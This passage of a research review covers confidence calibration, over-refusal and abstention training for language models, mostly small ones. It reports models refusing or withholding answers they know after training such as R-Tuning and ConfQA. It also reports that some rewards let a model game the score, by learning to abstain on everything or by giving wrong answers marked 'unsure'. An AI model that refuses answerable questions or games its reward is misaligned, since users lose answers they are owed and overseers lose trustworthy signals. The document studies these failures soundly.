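| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Unhelpful passages, refuse if unknown | 3.9% | 27.0% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Helpful passages, always answer | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 82.7% |

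R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal when the passages were unhelpful. Training with unhelpful passages reduced over-refusal and gave the best overall accuracy in that condition, but the trained model sometimes refused even when a passage contained the answer. The untrained model did best when there was a helpful passage, so the better choice depends on how often the search finds one.

Training can make a model less hesitant even when some of the examples teach it to say "I don't know". Joren and colleagues used that as the target reply in 20% of their examples, and both Llama and Mistral abstained less after training than before, because the other 80% had taught them to answer.

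The AAAI study's proposed remedy compares the model's uncertainty, U, with and without the passages:

ΔU = U(with passages) − U(without passages)

The system uses U(without passages) and ΔU to estimate whether the model can answer from memory or from the passages, and considers abstaining only if neither seems good enough. With ten unhelpful passages, a single confidence threshold made the untrained model refuse 77.0% of the questions it could answer from memory. The two-stage method reduced that to 28.2% and raised overall accuracy from 43.7% to 52.3%. But its combined precision and recall score for right answers was only 0.240, compared with 0.231 when refusals were left to Qwen, so most of the gain over that baseline seems to come from better refusals. Estimating uncertainty twice from repeated answers would also be slow on a phone.

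### When extra passages raise confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found a different effect when they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. In their controlled tests, Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model of the same size always received a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. Adding irrelevant passages, or related ones that did not answer the question, raised the models' average confidence and made it less accurate.

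Contradictory passages, which supported a wrong answer, harmed calibration most. The models chose one of the conflicting answers and were, on average, about as confident as with the right passage alone, although the conflict should have lowered their confidence.

These findings are compatible with the AAAI study because the two studies used different passages and measured doubt differently. Liu and colleagues kept the right passage in the prompt, which gave the models good reason to answer, whereas the AAAI study removed it in the condition that caused over-refusal. Liu and colleagues also used irrelevant passages with no connection to the question, while the AAAI researchers chose search results that looked relevant.

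Liu and colleagues also measured doubt by the confidence percentage a model stated, whereas over-refusal is measured by counting refusals. These measures gave different results in the AAAI study when all the passages were unhelpful. The models refused more often but were too confident in the answers they gave. Comparing the measures directly would require giving a model the same passages for both, recording whether it refuses, then making it guess and state its confidence.

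Liu and colleagues also wrote rules for handling unreliable passages. A model should ignore irrelevant text, and it should rely on its own memory if the passages conflict or none of them helps. They tried putting the rules in the prompt, then trained the models on about 2,000 examples of reasoning that followed them. The table gives averages over four question sets with noisy passages.

| Model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, rules in prompt | ECE, trained | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, rules in prompt | AUROC, trained |
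|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

The prompt reduced calibration error for all four models, but for three of them it made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training improved both measures.

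### Using confidence to decide when to search

A system can also measure the model's confidence first and search for documents only when the model is unsure, which saves time if the model already knows the answer.

Suppose a model is asked 50 familiar questions, which it gets right from memory 90% of the time, and 50 obscure ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. If it searches, it gets both kinds right 80% of the time. The system should therefore search when the model's chance of being right from memory is below 80%. The table shows what happens if the system uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to search.

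| Model | Confidence, familiar questions | Confidence, obscure questions | Searches | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90% | 20% | 50 | 85 |
| Underconfident | 70% | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 85% | 0 | 55 |

The underconfident model makes 50 needless searches and loses 5 right answers because search results sometimes mislead it. The overconfident model never searches and loses 30 right answers.

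A different threshold for each model would fix both. If the overconfident model searched whenever its confidence was below 90%, and the underconfident one whenever it was below 50%, each would make 50 searches and get 85 answers right. This works because both models are more confident on familiar questions. No threshold could help a model that states 95% every time, and many small models come close to this. Another option is to correct the confidence scores before applying a threshold, as researchers have tried for selective retrieval with Qwen3 4B.

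*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested a method called BeyondUncertainty on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The method asks the model for a provisional answer and a confidence score, then searches if the score is below a threshold. All three models were overconfident. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% confidence, but its answers exactly matched the correct ones only 36.4% of the time. The best thresholds on separate validation questions were therefore very high, at 90% for Claude and 100% for the other two, where anything short of complete certainty triggered a search.

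Across six question sets, the method retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always searching. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, was slightly higher (0.483 compared with 0.467). But total token use rose by 28.2% because asking for the provisional answer took extra text. Confidence predicted only modestly well which questions would benefit from a search (AUROC 0.628).

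Some of the gain in F1 must have come from the extra step of asking for confidence or from random variation, rather than from choosing when to search. On one question set, GPT-5.5 searched for every question, yet scored 0.015 higher than when the system always searched without asking for confidence. On another, it skipped 1.2% of the searches, which could raise average F1 by at most 0.012, but the score rose by 0.034. After correction for multiple tests, only three of the 18 comparisons with always searching were statistically significant, and one of those favored always searching.

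In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches when the model replies that it is unsure. They don't use the model's stated confidence to trigger searches because they found it too high to be reliable. To make the "unsure" reply more informative, they train the model with a method called ConfQA. They have it answer 3,000 simple factual questions, then train it to give the correct answer where it was right and "I am unsure about the answer" where it was wrong. The training prompt includes the instruction "Answer only if you are confident".

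The researchers tested each model before and after training, with and without that instruction. The table gives the percentages of right, unsure and wrong replies to questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. "Unsure" also includes other replies that do not attempt an answer.

| Model | Untrained, no instruction | Untrained, instruction | Trained, no instruction | Trained, instruction |
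|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 / 22 / 26 | 47 / 27 / 26 | 49 / 34 / 18 | 32 / 63 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 / 26 / 53 | 12 / 64 / 24 | 22 / 51 / 28 | 8 / 89 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 / 5 / 76 | 21 / 4 / 75 | 22 / 39 / 39 | 6 / 92 / 2 |

Before training, the instruction made Qwen withhold almost half of the answers it would otherwise have got right, although it withheld even more wrong ones. Gemma barely reacted to it. After training, the same instruction sharply reduced right answers in all three models. Without the instruction, the trained models still gave about as many right answers as before, so they had not forgotten these facts. Training made the models much more responsive to a confidence instruction, which led them to withhold answers they knew.

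Those lost answers lead to needless searches. The original Llama 70B got 48% of the questions wrong or did not answer them, so it needed a search on those. The trained version was unsure on 63% and answered another 5% wrongly. If that 5% all needed a search, about 20 of its 63 searches per 100 questions were unnecessary and about 68% were useful. Huang and colleagues report a higher figure, 75.8%, because their formula counts the 5% as if the system had searched for them.

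For Qwen and Gemma, the same calculation gives about 13 needless searches per 100 questions, or roughly 15% of their searches. They kept a smaller share of their right answers than Llama did, but they had far fewer right answers. Underconfidence in a small model therefore causes fewer needless searches on obscure questions than it would on questions the model can usually answer.

Huang and colleagues measured the time saved for only the 70B model. Their system starts the search while the model is answering and stops it if the model gives an answer. On CRAG, a set of simple and complex factual questions, the median response time fell from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds compared with always searching, and accuracy was slightly higher (62.3% versus 61.1%). On SimpleQA, where the trained model was unsure about 93% of the questions, the median fell by only 0.1 seconds.

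## Can recalibration or training do what prompts cannot?

A developer who can't get accurate confidence scores from a small model by prompting it can instead rescale the scores after the model has written them, or train the model further. Rescaling requires only some questions with known answers, and it can correct scores that are generally too high or too low. Training can sometimes make the scores better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling can't do.

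### Two ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both convert a confidence score c into log-odds, adjust it, and convert it back:

logit(c) = ln[c / (1 − c)]

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The developer chooses T, or a and b, to make the new scores match accuracy on the questions with known answers. A temperature T above 1 moves every score toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves every score away from 50%.

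Suppose a model states 70% beside every answer and is right 90% of the time. The temperature that corrects it is

T = logit(0.70) / logit(0.90) = 0.847 / 2.197 = 0.39

Claude 3 Haiku was close to this case on the college admission reading questions. But the same temperature that raises a score of 60% to 74% lowers a score of 40% to 26%, so it worsens underconfidence on right answers that the model rated below 50%. It also does nothing for questions the model answered with "I don't know", unless the system makes the model guess and rate the guess.

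### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Shen proved three results about rescaling and about deciding which answers to trust. The first covers any rescaling function g that always gives a higher score a higher result. In that case

g(c) ≥ g(t) exactly when c ≥ t

so a threshold of g(t) on the new scores accepts the same answers as a threshold of t on the old ones. The system faces the same choices between coverage and errors as before, and AUROC doesn't change. All 22 of the Platt curves that Shen fitted, one for each combination of model and question set, have this property.

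The second result concerns temperature scaling when every score is above 50% but accuracy is below 50%. A score above 50% has positive log-odds, and dividing a positive number by T leaves it positive, so every new score is still above 50%. It follows that

ECE ≥ mean new confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy

Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of ARC-Challenge right. Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 50%, so it could not bring the model's ECE below 0.245. It reduced ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling, whose constant b can move scores across 50%, reduced it to 0.030. The original scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so Platt scaling probably gave nearly every answer a score of about 25%. Such scores are accurate on average but useless for choosing which answers to check.

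In eight of the 22 cases, the best temperature was the highest one Shen allowed. Shen reports that all eight are within one percentage point of the theoretical limit, but in the paper's table three are 1.5 to 3 points above it.

The mirror image is not in Shen's paper, but the same argument proves it. If every score is below 50% and accuracy is above 50%, the log-odds are negative and remain negative at any temperature, so

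ECE ≥ accuracy − mean new confidence > accuracy − 0.5

If a model states 30% confidence and is right 80% of the time, temperature scaling would leave its ECE above 0.30 at any temperature. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = 2.23 would raise the 30% to 80%. Small models seldom state confidence this low, but other confidence signals can be this low.

Shen's third result shows how 200 questions with known answers can certify an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose n of the model's answers are above the threshold and k of those are wrong. If future questions come from the same source, k follows a binomial distribution that depends on the true error rate. The certified limit is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. A higher true rate would make so few errors even less likely, so the limit holds with 95% certainty. A developer choosing among m thresholds has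 to use 5%/m for each to keep the total risk of a false certificate at or below 5%.

This procedure certified only three of the 22 cases at a limit of 20% errors.

| Model | Question set | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The method certified no model at a 10% error limit. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance, certification at that limit allows at most 12 errors in 200 answers. Qwen2.5 14B, the most accurate model, got 8.2% of ARC-Challenge wrong, which would be about 16 errors in 200. More labelled questions might have been enough to certify it.

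Under the certificate for TruthfulQA, the 14B model holds back more than half of its right answers. Per 100 questions, it gives about 37 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and passes the other 56 to a person. It would have got about 41 of those 56 right.

The corrections also don't carry over well. When Shen set thresholds on ARC-Challenge and used them on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. In the 14 cases where temperature scaling worked normally, the average ECE was 0.155 when models shared one temperature per question set and 0.072 when each model had its own for each set. A developer therefore needs labelled questions for each model and each type of question.

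### Is there a better signal than the stated number?

If rescaling can't improve the ranking of answers, a system needs a signal that ranks them better. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared several such signals in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The main zero-shot signals, which need no training data, were the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the probability of "yes" when the model is asked beforehand whether it can answer correctly. Nguyen also trained a simple classifier on about 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions to predict from a question's wording whether the model would get it right.

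| Signal | AUROC on MMLU-Pro | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| Yes/no self-assessment | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Trained classifier | 0.662 | 0.546 |

The classifier had learned from its training data which MMLU-Pro questions were hard, so it did about as well as token probability on questions of that kind but little better than chance on TriviaQA. Agreement between two answers was a weak signal on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 depending on the model.

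Token probability is still of limited help in deciding which questions to pass to a larger model. Nguyen simulated a system that sends the questions with the lowest scores to a large cloud model. On MMLU-Pro, the small models averaged 35.8% accuracy and the cloud model reached 78.7%. Sending 40% of the questions to the cloud raised accuracy to 55.8%, but sending a random 40% would be expected to raise it to about 53%. Selecting questions by score therefore added only about 3 of the 20 points gained.

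*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found an even weaker signal in token entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Right and wrong answers had the same average entropy, close to zero, so no threshold could separate them.

Nguyen also found that when a prompt included a note that a search had returned nothing relevant, the model tended to say it couldn't answer, even when it could have answered from memory. The solution was to leave out any mention of the failed search, so that the model saw the same prompt as it would have without a search.

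### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters to estimate, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote a number while the trained ones gave their estimate through an added output layer.

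The models had partly learned to predict something other than accuracy. On questions similar to the training data, their estimates followed accuracy. On less similar questions, the estimates more closely followed consistency, which measures how strongly a model favors one option, whether or not it is right:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its chance of being right is 0.01. Trained confidence would be far too high on such a question. For Qwen3.5 9B on new medical topics, confidence correlated with consistency at 0.94 and with accuracy at 0.81. Confidence was slightly too low on questions the model got right about half the time, and much too high on many that it consistently got wrong.

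Consistency is useful because a model can measure it on any subject, while its past accuracy helps only on familiar ones. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently. If so, more training of this kind would not remove them.

This training did not directly reduce the number of right answers, but the trained copy can no longer answer questions. Since the training changed only a small set of added parameters, a system could presumably turn them on when making the estimate and off when answering.

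### Repairing confidence after reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, kept both abilities in one model. They measured confidence by asking Qwen3 4B whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Like most current models, Qwen3 4B was trained with reinforcement learning, which they argue pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1 because it rewards successful replies rather than accurate probabilities.

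They then trained it on example answers for seven tasks, including examples of judging its own right and wrong answers. For open questions, the right answers came from the model itself, so that training would disrupt its abilities less. The table sorts the model's TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence and shows four of them.

| Group | Confidence before | Right before | Confidence after | Right after |
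|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% | 17% | 12% | 5% |
| Fifth | 100% | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| Eighth | 100% | 82% | 86% | 91% |
| Highest | 100% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Before training, the model was underconfident in its lowest-rated answers and very overconfident in the middle ones. Afterward, its scores were much closer to accuracy, though slightly too low for its best answers. Average ECE across the seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034. AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.829 to 0.908, which neither temperature nor Platt scaling could have achieved.

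Accuracy on TriviaQA fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, while average accuracy across all seven tasks rose.

Further reinforcement learning on the same data instead left one group of answers with a confidence of only 1%, even though 44% of them were right. This is a clear case of underconfidence in a small model, but the confidence here is a probability rather than a number the model generates as text.

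Xie and colleagues also used the scores to decide when to search for documents. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions searched only from 25% to 31%, because few scores lay in between. With the retrained model, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the retrained model searched for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

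### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for an answer the model knows. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

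p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, at p². A model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Without the first y, a model could get the maximum reward of zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, some with essential documents missing. Their training produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On six other question sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, average accuracy was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning (56.2% compared with 53.9%) and ECE was lower (0.21 compared with 0.46). One variant, which first learned from written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, got far fewer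 answers right on unfamiliar subjects.

The term (q − p)² penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) constructed rewards that penalize one more than the other without rewarding deliberate mistakes. The trained models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalized less. A reward that penalizes underconfidence more might therefore correct it, though a badly chosen reward could make a model underconfident.

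This kind of training doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3 14B with a similar reward on TriviaQA. After 437 steps, the model's mean stated confidence was still 91 to 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69 and 81%. Training the same model on example confidence scores derived from its internal activity reduced ECE to 0.031. The researchers had done little to tune the reinforcement learning, so it might still work with better tuning.

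### Rewarding abstention

A developer can also train a model to say "I don't know" by scoring abstention above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When the reward treated abstentions and wrong answers the same, abstention soon fell to nearly zero. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the three-way reward fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right.

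Such a reward can also make a model abstain too often. The usual training method samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) found that most of the groups from which a model learns when to abstain contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores higher in those groups, so the model can learn to abstain on everything before it finds the answers it could get right.

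Changing the reward gives little control over how often the model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* kept the reward for wrong answers at −1 and raised the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9. Coverage fell abruptly, and raising the abstention reward as far as 0 did not lower it much further. This is probably because the usual method divides rewards by their spread within each group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 1.

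*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) used a more precise reward. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". It is rewarded for marking an answer "sure" if at least half of the ten answers share its meaning, and "unsure" otherwise. It earns a separate reward for being right. The system treats "unsure" as an abstention.

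The table shows the percentage of all questions that each version answered correctly. None of these question sets was used for training. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google.

| Model and question set | Always answers | Prompt with "sure/unsure" examples | R-Tuning | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 68.4 | 51.7 | 26.3 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 37.1 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
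| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 65.3 | 53.1 | 14.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 51.7 | 49.8 | 15.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 27.6 | 21.9 | 4.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciQ | 68.8 | 57.3 | 19.9 | 58.0 |

R-Tuning trains a model to decline questions it got wrong, but in every row it also made the model withhold most of the answers it had got right. On TriviaQA, Llama had got 68 of every 100 questions right, and the published scores imply that R-Tuning made it withhold about 35 of those answers, while the confidence reward made it withhold only about 3. Both estimates assume that training taught the model no new answers.

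The reward's main advantage over the prompt was in catching errors. On Natural Questions, the trained Llama gave fewer right answers than the prompted one, but it was much better at abstaining when it couldn't answer correctly. Its F1 score for abstention, which combines precision and recall, was 72.5, compared with 18.0 for the prompted model.

Without the reward for correct answers, Qwen abstained on almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

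### Reporting its own consistency

A model can also learn to report how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is true. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google, 2026) calls this "faithful" confidence. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 PopQA questions.

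In training, the model writes several replies to each question and gives a confidence score for every sentence. Agreement among the replies provides an estimate of its real confidence. The reward depends mainly on how well the two match, with smaller parts for correctness, calibration and format. The model then predicts how well its scores match, and replies with above-average scores get more weight if this prediction was accurate:

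weight = 2 − (predicted match − actual match)²

Results on ten question sets, with faithfulness measured from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% |
| with a special prompt | 0.67 | 28% |
| after training | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 55% |
| with a special prompt | 0.63 | 51% |
| after training | 0.83 | 57% |

Training improved faithfulness much more than the prompt did. Each model gave 3 or 4 fewer right answers per 100 with the prompt, but neither lost right answers on average after training. Both trained models scored higher on faithfulness than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), although those models had only the special prompt and were far more accurate. The extra weighting mattered most for Qwen, whose faithfulness fell to 0.51 after training without that weighting.

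Faithful confidence would help with right answers that a model gives consistently but words too doubtfully, though not with wrong answers that it repeats.

### Handing uncertain questions to a larger model

When a small model withholds a right answer, a larger model may still supply it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system for this, COREA, in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward for right answers and a penalty equal to the difference between its stated confidence and its success rate over eight attempts. When its confidence is below 69%, COREA passes the question to a 32-billion-parameter model.

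Training reduced the small model's ECE from 0.45 to 0.12 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.72. Its accuracy rose from 52.8% to 67.8%, slightly above the 66.9% it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the confidence penalty did not lower overall accuracy.

| Questions | Sent to the large model | Cost compared with the large model alone | Accuracy compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
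| Mathematics like the training set | 60% | −6.7% | −1.5 points |
| Other mathematics | 36% | −21.5% | −1.7 points |
| Science and common sense | 59% | −16.8% | −1.7 points |

With only ordinary reinforcement learning, the small model was so overconfident that it sent just 1% of the first set to the large model, and accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with the large model alone. A version trained with the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used sent 73%. In a system like this, too much caution wastes money more than it loses right answers. Sending that many questions cost 2.5% more than using the large model for everything, because the system paid for both models on most questions.

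Zhang and colleagues tested mainly mathematics and reasoning, where a small model can improve with training. It can't work out a date it doesn't have stored in the same way, so it might have to pass more recall questions to the larger model. The method also requires a connection to that model.
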